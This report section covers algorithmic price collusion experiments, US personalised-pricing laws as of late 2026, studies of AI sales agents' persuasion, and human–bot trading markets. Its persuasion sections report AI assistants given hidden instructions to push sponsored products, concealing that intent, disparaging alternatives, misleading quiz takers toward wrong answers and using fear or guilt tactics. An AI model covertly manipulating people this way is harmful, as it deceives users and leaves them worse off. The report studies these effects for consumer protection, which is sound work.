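Many sellers still set their own prices, and they may be outmatched too. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) had groups of three sellers repeatedly choose between a high and a low price. In some groups, an algorithm chose for one of the sellers. It started with the high price, then chose it again with a probability equal to the share of its two rivals who had chosen it in the previous round.

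When nobody knew whether an algorithm was present, sellers by the third game chose the high price 51% of the time in groups with the algorithm and 22% in groups without it. When everyone knew, the figures were 38% and 28%, a difference that could be chance. The algorithm's owner earned less than the two people because they sometimes undercut the algorithm. An earlier version of the study, *Hybrid collusion*, found no significant effect with four sellers.

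Werner found the opposite for three sellers. Two people and one Q-learning program charged an average price of 1.32, compared with 1.86 for three people, although the difference was only marginally significant. His program returns to the high price only after all three sellers have charged the same price. The two people had to work this out and coordinate, and most pairs failed. Normann and Sternberg's algorithm reciprocated halfway when only one rival cooperated. Both experiments used simulated customers, but real customers would have benefited from the sellers' failure to coordinate in Werner's.

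A person facing two of Werner's programs could earn 180 and 20 in alternate rounds by charging 3 when the programs charged 4 and 1 when they charged 1. That averages 100 a round, compared with 80 for cooperating. Only about 29% of people played this way by the third game, while 48% cooperated and 22% always charged the low price. The programs had stopped learning before the experiment began, so they never adapted to the people who exploited them.

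### The law in December 2026

American states and cities have acted quickly on personalised pricing. The table draws mainly on a National Law Review summary of the law as of 2 September 2026 and on Smalley's November report.

| Place | What the rule requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Sellers must say when an algorithm used a buyer's personal data to set the price. A newer bill would ban the practice. | Disclosure rule in force since November 2025. The governor had not signed the ban by 13 November 2026. |
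| New York City | Businesses may not use personal data to charge people different prices. Fines go up to $1,000 per violation. | The council passed it 44–5 on 12 November 2026. It was not yet law the next day. |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not personalise prices. Other online sellers must generally disclose it if it raises the price. | Takes effect on 1 July 2027. |
| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for most groceries. | In force since 1 October 2026. |
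| New Jersey | Sellers may not use personal data such as location, browsing history and income to set individual prices. | Signed on 23 July 2026. |
| California | Competitors may not use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting its prices. | In force since 1 January 2026. |
| FTC | Sellers should disclose personalised prices where buyers wouldn't expect them. | Proposed on 19 August 2026. |

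New York's required notice reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" and would appear on discounts as well as surcharges. Connecticut's states that the price "WAS INCREASED", so a shopper who sees it knows to look elsewhere.

Accounts of New Jersey's law differ. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes a ban for groceries, with penalties of up to $50,000 and a right for buyers to sue for three times their losses. WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act* describes a law covering goods and services generally, with fines of $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for later ones. Maryland's law doesn't let buyers sue, and gives a seller 45 days to fix a violation before the state can act. A California bill on personalised pricing had passed one chamber and was before the state Senate in June, according to Mondaq's *The Price Isn’t Right* (2026).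 Seattle adopted a ban in October.

The FTC accepts that Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright, as Mondaq's *All Eyes On Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains. It proposes instead to treat secrecy about the practice as possible deception. Under the proposal, a seller should disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for it, and the types of data used. According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* (2026), it would be enough to tell a shopper that a price reflects her estimated willingness to pay, based on her past purchases at the same store. Calling the price "specially selected" could be misleading.

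Schwartz, Jones and colleagues point out in *Second Sweep* that the proposal creates no new legal duties and leaves open whether a fully disclosed personalised price could still be unfair. In April 2026 the FTC had also begun work on a possible rule about grocery delivery fees, and asked whether delivery apps tell people when their prices are personalised.

Tacit collusion is largely outside competition law, which generally requires an agreement. Clark and Ershov note that a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries. The authorities have had more success with shared software. RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords, settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025 and accepted limits on sharing data between clients. Connecticut has banned software that uses competitors' private data to recommend rents. But California's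 rule on shared algorithms wouldn't apply if two petrol stations bought different programs and each program learned to punish the other station's price cuts.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. Bichler and colleagues' results imply that such a test would have to reproduce a company's whole set-up, because the same model can compete in one set-up and keep prices high in another.

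### Bans or disclosure

The case for disclosure is that it lets a buyer protect herself. If she knows a store has used her data, she can compare prices, log out or go elsewhere, while customers like Cal keep their discounts. How well this works depends on whether buyers understand which information reveals what they would pay.

*Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) reports an experiment in which Americans were offered a ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5, at a price an algorithm set from their survey answers. People could manipulate the algorithm to some extent, but they did much worse when it used their film ratings than when it used answers more closely related to the ticket. They also asked for privacy less often when the pricing model was complex. They seem not to have realised that film ratings could reveal anything about what they would pay.

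The buyer lost here by being the weaker player in the sense used throughout this report. A more capable agent in the same position could have worked out that the ratings mattered and answered accordingly. The FTC's requirement to name the types of data would help with this mistake, though perhaps not if the list ran to hundreds of items. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans* (2026) that the agency should also limit harmful uses of personal data and give people control over how sellers use it.

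A ban protects people who never read notices or have nowhere else to shop. In the phone case example, the price returns to $20 for everyone, so Ann pays $10 less and Cal goes without. Opponents worry most about buyers like Cal. The head of the New Jersey Business and Industry Association warned that stores might drop loyalty schemes and coupons, and the state's governor replied that the law doesn't target those discounts.

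Every ban so far exempts some kinds of discount, and these exemptions could make the ban ineffective. A seller could set a list price of $30 and send Ben a $10 coupon and Cal a $20 one. All three buyers would then pay the same prices as under perfect personalised pricing, without anyone paying a surcharge. To prevent this, New York State's bill would require discounts to meet conditions on eligibility, uniformity and the use of data. A ban that only stops sellers raising prices above the list price would be easier to get around.

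Neither approach helps a driver in a town where both petrol stations use pricing software. An AI agent in her place would face the same two prices, so she loses because of her position in the market, not because she is slow or forgetful. Publishing prices may make things worse for her. Germany collects and publishes petrol prices so that drivers can compare them, but Clark and Ershov point out that this also gives the algorithms data to train on and lets them spot any station that undercuts the others.

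A seller can also keep its prices the same for everyone and change which products each shopper sees. In a hypothetical example from the FTC's 2025 report, a customer profiled as a new parent sees the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. Everyone who finds a given thermometer pays the same for it, so a ban on personalised prices probably wouldn't apply. The FTC's proposal doesn't cover targeted advertising either, according to GALA's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026).

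## AI sales agents and persuasion

A store can choose which televisions to list first, and it can also have an AI sales agent answer a shopper's doubts about the set it is promoting and give her reasons not to buy the others. Several experiments have measured how well this persuades people and whether they notice.

### Two thousand readers choose a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The books cost $7.40 on average, but participants paid nothing and expected to receive their choice afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

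Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The others chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The mildest version of the assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to choose a sponsored book.

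| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with persuasion that the assistant tried to hide | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

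Replacing the search engine with a neutral chat made little difference. Making the chat persuasive raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 points, so persuasion changed the choice of nearly half the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book. The five models were about equally persuasive, which suggests that a retailer could use any of them.

The labels and warning lowered the figure by 5.7 points. With about 400 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance or to a modest benefit from labelling, but the experiment shows that most of the persuasive effect remained despite the labels.

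Only 22% of people reported noticing any promotion when the assistant didn't hide its attempts to persuade them. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it was promoting. When the assistant tried to hide its purpose, the share who noticed fell to 15%, but the assistant sold fewer sponsored books. A retailer that concealed the persuasion to avoid complaints would therefore lose some sales, but would still sell much more than with search results alone.

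The assistants praised sponsored books in almost every conversation and wrote 67 more words about them than about the others. But the tactics most closely associated with success discouraged people from choosing the alternatives. The assistants attached caveats to unsponsored books or described them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. Because the models chose their own tactics, this correlation doesn't prove which ones worked. Outright false claims were rare, so a rule that only banned lying would have allowed most of this sales talk.

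### Were the shoppers worse off?

A reader who takes the sponsored book loses something only if she would have enjoyed another one more. To see whether people valued their picks, Salvi and colleagues offered each participant $1 in exchange for the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. Most who had kept their book did so again, but the share keeping it fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups, 3 points in the neutral chat group and 1 point in the search group.

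Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction. That is plausible, but the test is weak. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, so few people in any group cared much about their book. A fall of 5 points from around 35% also means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. More importantly, participants weighed the book against a dollar, not against the book they would have picked without the sales talk. Someone who values the sponsored book at $2 and another at $4 would turn down the dollar and still be $2 worse off.

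The design also limited how much anyone could lose, because the sponsored book was among the five closest matches to the reader's request that each of the assistant's searches returned. A real store might promote a poorer match or a more expensive product. It might also choose promotions that suit the customer, which would make persuasion both more effective and less harmful.

Experiments on money and health suggest that how well AI persuades people depends on the topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiment, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a riskier one, and the model had a hidden instruction to favour one of them. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one fund. People who talked to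 the model were more likely than the comparison group to move towards the favoured fund and to stake what they believed was a cash bonus on their chosen split. Results for health supplements were mixed, and one version of the model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from one market may not apply to another.

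The best field evidence on customers is more favourable to sales chatbots. In autumn 2023, a large international shopping platform ran a randomised trial with 44,614 customers who had asked for help before buying. Some got an AI chatbot and others got an automatic message saying no help was available. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, because more people bought something. The average buyer spent about the same amount in both groups. Prices were also the same.

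Returns didn't rise, as they should have if the chatbot had talked many people into buying things they didn't want, and ratings may have improved slightly. Returns can understate regret because sending something back takes effort, but these results are still better evidence about customers' welfare than their willingness to keep a free e-book.

A message saying that no help is available is a weak baseline, so Fang and colleagues also compared the chatbot with human agents and found that the two performed about equally well. When human staff took over the harder cases from the chatbot, customers spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, although the difference was marginally significant.

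Across the platform's various uses of AI, newer and less active customers responded the most. They may simply have had more questions, or they may have been easier to persuade. Fang and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the platform didn't share the conversations. (One of the researchers worked for the platform, and two others were consultants to it.)

The platform's chatbot answered questions from people who had asked for help, while Salvi and colleagues' assistant had instructions to push particular products. A chatbot that tells a customer whether a lamp will fit her sockets can increase sales and leave her better off. But she can't tell from the conversation whether the assistant has been instructed to push particular products.

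### What makes an AI persuasive

The most detailed evidence on why some AI systems persuade better than others comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's ratings 41% more than a 200-word message that the same model wrote.

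Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a mass of text, could matter more. Two same-sized versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

The researchers also tried post-training models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained less than a point on average.

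Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on records of one group of people, then used it to steer another. A retailer could do the same with its own chat logs, counting a conversation as successful if it led to a purchase. The retailer wouldn't need the most advanced model on the market.

Persuasion also depended on the model's instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction simply to persuade. The successful methods all put many checkable claims into a conversation, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

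Personalisation added little to political persuasion. Giving a model someone's age, politics and reasons for their opinion added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. In the book experiment, however, personalised descriptions of sponsored books were associated with success. One possible reason is that people differ more in what makes them want to read a particular novel than in which arguments about taxes persuade them. A store's data on a customer could therefore help more with selling than the political results suggest.

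The set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive were also less accurate. In those set-ups, the models made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were rated accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

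However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of good ones.

Obvious manipulation is also a poor guide to influence. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini a hidden goal in political conversations and told it either just to pursue that goal or to do so using tactics such as fear and guilt. The second instruction raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 9% to 30% but didn't make the model significantly more persuasive. An auditor counting manipulative phrases would have rated the second version much worse, though both had about the same effect on people. This complicates legal bans on manipulation, which a later section discusses.

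### AI against human persuaders

Shops already employ human salespeople, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and humans. AI was ahead by 0.02 on a standardised scale where 0.2 usually counts as a small effect.

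That average is weak evidence about current systems. It includes only studies collected by May 2025, several of which used GPT-3. Seven of the 12 comparisons involved single written messages, without the back-and-forth that makes AI more persuasive. Results varied widely between studies, as one would expect from such a mix.

One of the seven was an early version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People took a quiz for money while a chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human partners earned more if they succeeded. Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human partners 59.9%.

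Claude's lead over human partners was larger when it argued for the wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 62% when a human partner was trying to mislead them and 55% when Claude was. The lower scores cost them money, so this is one of the few experiments to show people losing something they wanted because an AI had persuaded them. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was roughly level with the human partners overall but better at misleading people.

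Newer models have beaten much stronger human opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of political conversation and offered skilled human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
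|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap a little.

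AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to give real money. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it could write in the time available. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, so there is little sign that it argued more skilfully sentence for sentence.

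On this evidence, current AI is more persuasive than people in typed conversations between strangers. It is less certain that AI also outsells a good salesperson, because the experiment didn't include experienced salespeople and prevented people from pasting in prepared answers, which a human agent on a shop's chat line can normally do. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a paper from a company that sells AI sales agents, describes a test by Su and colleagues with simulated customers, in which the best of 15 models matched junior and mid-level Chinese salespeople but not experts.

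### Outmatched by an equal

An AI that persuades no better than a human salesperson can still leave a shopper worse off, because the AI is so much cheaper to run. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, far more than the donation of at most £1 it could bring in. For the same reason, shops have mostly kept skilled salespeople for things like cars and kitchens. The platform in Fang and colleagues' experiment had too few human agents to answer questions before a sale, and AI let it answer everybody. This brings both good advice and sales pressure to people buying cheap things. As in haggling, the agent can also keep going for longer than the customer.

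Persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This protects voters more than shoppers, because a voter may have months to reconsider before an election, while a shopper often pays within minutes. The agent can also try again on the shopper's next visit.

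Then there is scale. A retailer can try different sales pitches on thousands of customers, see which ones lead to purchases and use the best one everywhere the next day. Human sales staff vary, so a customer who dislikes one can find another. If a chain gives all its agents the same instruction, every branch and every chat window will push the same product. (Several AI participants in a single group discussion raise different problems, which a later section covers.)

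### Noticing and resisting

People who notice that an AI sales agent is steering them can still be swayed. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had people make an imaginary purchase after talking to a GPT-4 assistant that favoured one of two products. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. Most participants (61%) noticed the steering, which worked somewhat less well on them but still worked.

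People are also bad at judging whether an AI's claims are true. In the 2026 political experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener thought their partner had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

People do better when they have something to check the AI against. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question. Liu and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer when Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards. A shopper can learn the same way if a jacket the assistant recommended falls apart, but she will seldom discover that one it dismissed was better.

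Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient human workers did, but telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by almost 80%. Disclosure may no longer have this effect now that so many people use AI every day. A customer of Walmart's Sparky already knows it is a machine, but she would also need to know which products it has been told to push.

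Even that might not be enough if an assistant steers the shopper before any recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to test an assistant that chooses its questions to suit a sponsor. Suppose a store wants to sell a television with an excellent picture and poor sound. Its assistant asks the shopper how much she cares about picture quality and never mentions sound. She answers truthfully, and a second program that has no information about the sponsorship recommends the television that best matches her answers. Nothing in the recommendation is false, and there is no sponsored ranking to label, but she may have cared most about sound.

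Shoppers have at least one easy defence, which is to ask the assistant for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested. Asking for a table probably helps because it makes the assistant treat every product in the same way, which leaves less room to praise one and neglect the rest. However, the request didn't solve the problem for harmful products. Shoppers also have to think of asking, and in the book experiment more than three-quarters of the people facing unconcealed persuasion noticed nothing that would have prompted them to.

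## Markets where people trade alongside AI agents

A person who trades shares or betting contracts on an exchange sees only prices, so she usually can't tell whether the offer she accepts came from another person, a simple program that follows fixed rules, or an AI agent. Economists understand fairly well how she can lose to a faster or better-informed trader. Most measurements so far involve simple programs, because few experiments have put people and AI agents in the same market.

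### How a stale offer costs its owner

Most exchanges let traders post offers and leave them open. Suppose a share is worth $10, and Ruth posts an offer to buy at $9.95 and another to sell at $10.05. The 10-cent gap between the two prices is called the spread. Whenever an ordinary buyer or seller accepts one of her offers, Ruth earns 5 cents.

Then the company announces a large order, and the share is now worth $10.50. Ruth needs a few seconds to read the news and withdraw her offer to sell. Before she can, a program that reacts in a thousandth of a second buys from her at $10.05, so she loses 45 cents. She can lose the same amount on bad news, if the share's value falls to $9.50 and a program sells her one for $9.95.

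If programs catch her like this once for every nine ordinary trades, her nine gains of 5 cents cancel out the loss. If they catch her in one trade out of five, she has to move her prices to $9.90 and $10.10 to break even. In general, she breaks even when each price is q × J away from the share's value, where q is the fraction of her trades that are with a program reacting to news, and J is how far the news moves the value. The wider spread passes her losses on to ordinary traders, who pay for the programs' profits even if they never trade with a program.

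A trader with better information can take Ruth's money in the same way. Suppose an AI agent has read hundreds of company filings and worked out that the share is really worth $10.50. It buys from Ruth at $10.05, and a faster connection would not have helped her because she didn't know there was anything to react to.

### Races that last millionths of a second

Latency arbitrage is profiting from an outdated offer mainly by being quick. It is hard to measure because ordinary market records show who got the trade but not who tried and failed. To measure it, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade.

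The study found an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. These firms took about 80% of the offers accepted in races but had posted only 42% of them, so on balance they took from everyone else. The data identify firms, so they don't show how much of the loss reached private individuals.

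Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. The average spread was just over 0.03% of a trade's value, so the saving on a £10,000 trade would be about 50p out of £3. They put the total across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year.

These races reward speed, and a language model that takes a second to answer would lose all of them. Even giving Ruth a program as fast as the others would help less than one might expect. If ten equally fast firms react to the same news and one of them owns the outdated offer, the other nine are trying to take it, and the owner gets there first only one time in ten. So most of the loss on her offers comes from the rule that the first message wins, and only a small part from her slowness. (A fast program could also earn money by taking other people's outdated offers, which Ruth can't do.)

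### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes changing that rule. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carries out all the trades at a single price. The 2013 draft suggested one second.

Suppose the good news arrives during an interval and Ruth is too slow to withdraw her offer at $10.05. Two programs want to buy her share, which is now worth $10.50. Being first no longer helps, so each has to outbid the other, and the price rises to nearly $10.50. Ruth sells at that price and loses almost nothing. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, describes this as replacing competition on speed with competition on price.

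A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an interval ends, which is one ten-thousandth of the tenth-of-a-second interval. That interval is still too short for Ruth to react, so her protection comes from the programs bidding against each other. If only one program has detected the news, it can still buy from her cheaply.

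The London data are strong evidence against one objection to the proposal, that widespread latency arbitrage is "a myth", as Bill Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-speed traders, called it in 2016. But they do support a milder objection, that the cost to any one investor is tiny. Someone who trades £10,000 of shares once a year would pay an extra 50p.

Batch trading would also be hard to introduce, because American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. If one exchange switches, traders may stay where most of the trading is. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space next to their computers, so they have a reason to keep the races going. A regulator could require every exchange to switch, but Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators don't broadly agree on what to do.

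Batch auctions also do little to offset an advantage in information. If only one trader's agent has worked out that Ruth's share is worth $10.50, nobody bids against it. Batch auctions would therefore be less help against AI agents whose main advantage is research.

### People and programs in one market

In 2001, Rajarshi Das and three colleagues at IBM published *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*, an early laboratory study of people and trading programs in the same market. In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can post or accept offers at any time. Earlier experiments had found that markets made up only of people, or only of programs, achieved nearly all of the possible gains from trade. When the IBM team mixed the two, the programs consistently earned more than the people, a gap that could not be seen in the results from separate markets.

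In a more recent experiment, programs and researchers bet on whether scientific findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran these markets in April 2023 with 97 researchers. The team had trained the programs, which were not language models, on the results of 402 earlier replications. Each program had $500 to spend on a market, compared with $25 for a person, and each second the system processed the programs' trades before the people's.

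In marketing, political science and education, where everyone traded alongside programs, 42 of 101 participants made a profit. This is weak evidence that the programs took money from people, because a formula set the prices and took the other side of every trade, so a person's loss wasn't necessarily a program's gain. Some participants also made no trades, and there is no comparison with what the same people would have earned without programs in the market.

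The results for accuracy are clearer, although there were only five studies to predict in each field. The table shows the average error in the final price. A market that always ended at even odds would have an error of 0.50.

| Field | Programs only | People and programs | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
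| Marketing | 0.43 | 0.49 | not run |
| Political science | 0.48 | 0.39 | not run |
| Education | 0.46 | 0.49 | not run |

In psychology, people did much better without the programs, possibly because the programs had far more money and pushed prices away from levels that reflected what the people knew.

### Comparisons of separate markets

Other recent studies compare markets of people with markets of language models, so they can't show how much a person would lose to a model. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a well-known experiment in which participants trade a share whose value is easy to calculate. The share pays an average dividend of 0.7 per round, and cash earns 5% interest, so the share is worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14.

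In 19 markets of people, prices tended to rise far above the true value of 14 and then crash. The average human price typically missed the true value by about 21, while prices in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o missed it by less than 1. Markets of Grok-2 or GPT-3.5 had bubbles more like the human ones. The study's mixed markets combined different language models and included no people.

The experiment can't show what would have happened if a Claude agent had joined one of the human markets. The agent might have sold its shares at 30 to people who would later get 14 for them, or it might have kept the price from reaching 30, which would have saved some people money.

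Newer models don't always trade so rationally. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a similar market with 14 more recent models and found that they expected recent price rises to continue and held on to losing shares for too long, as many human investors do. Changing the agents' instructions made bubbles larger or smaller. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with earlier human results in a market where sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need. More of the AI agents took part, but their trade was concentrated among fewer sellers.

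*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for judging how being weaker affects a trader's earnings. In each market, three AI agents received different clues about the answer to a yes-or-no question and traded on the answer. An agent earned more if it was more capable, and less if the average capability of its group was higher. Galanis notes that experiments with people have found the same pattern. A person could therefore expect to earn less as her opponents become more capable, even if her own skill stays the same, although nobody has tested this with people and current models in one market.

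However, in the hardest version of the puzzle, where each agent had to reason through several layers of what the others knew, the typical market ended at even odds and so gave no information. Models released in 2026 did better on the easier versions but not on this one. Most people also struggle beyond about two such layers.

### Who profits on Polymarket

Prediction markets provide better evidence about real money. On Polymarket, the largest one that publishes every trade, people buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino) analysed every account active from the start of 2025 to spring 2026. Accounts that looked automated made a combined $131 million, and all the other accounts together lost the same amount.

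Most of that profit went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000. More than half of the automated accounts lost money. The analysis guesses which accounts are bots based on how often they trade. It counts any account that averaged at least 50 trades per active day, or made at least 1,000 trades in total, so it would count a very active person as a bot and miss an AI agent that placed one bet a day.

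The finance researcher Joshua Della Vedova, who devised this test, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots. They lost money because they bought late, at bad prices. Suppose someone pays 90 cents for a contract on a candidate with an 88% chance of winning. He will be right 88% of the time and lose 2 cents on average. A program that pays 40 cents for a contract with a 45% chance of paying out is wrong more often than right, but gains 5 cents on average. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports that forecasting skill and trading skill were almost unrelated in Della Vedova's data.

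In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. The winners tended to post offers and wait, while the losers accepted other people's offers. This need not contradict Ruth's experience, because posting offers can be profitable for someone who prices them well and withdraws them in time.

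Some of the profits need no forecast. If the "yes" contract on a question costs 48 cents and the "no" contract costs 49, buying both guarantees a profit of 3 cents. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) explains that finding such opportunities across many related markets takes fast execution. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* cites the paper's estimate that traders took about $40 million from Polymarket this way in a year.

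A trader can also influence the outcome of a bet. Polymarket offers contracts on whether the price of bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. Someone who has bet on a rise can buy bitcoin on another exchange in the last few seconds to push the price above where it started. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) classified 821 of 243,155 accounts as manipulators. SMU, the Singapore university where one of the researchers works, reports that the manipulation moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones. A person could do this by hand, but a program can repeat it every five minutes all night.

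### Forecasting contests

The bots that Della Vedova studied profited from good timing, but AI systems have also become much better at forecasting. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth, and people third and fourth. The questions covered only about four months, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such results to exhibition matches.

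Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions separately. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the history.

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
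| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as big as the summer one about 94% of the time. The summer result is therefore a statistical tie, though either team could still be modestly better. In spring, with 99 questions, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way.

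Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. Metaculus reports that four of the ten beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the professionals, so the tie was only with the best bots.

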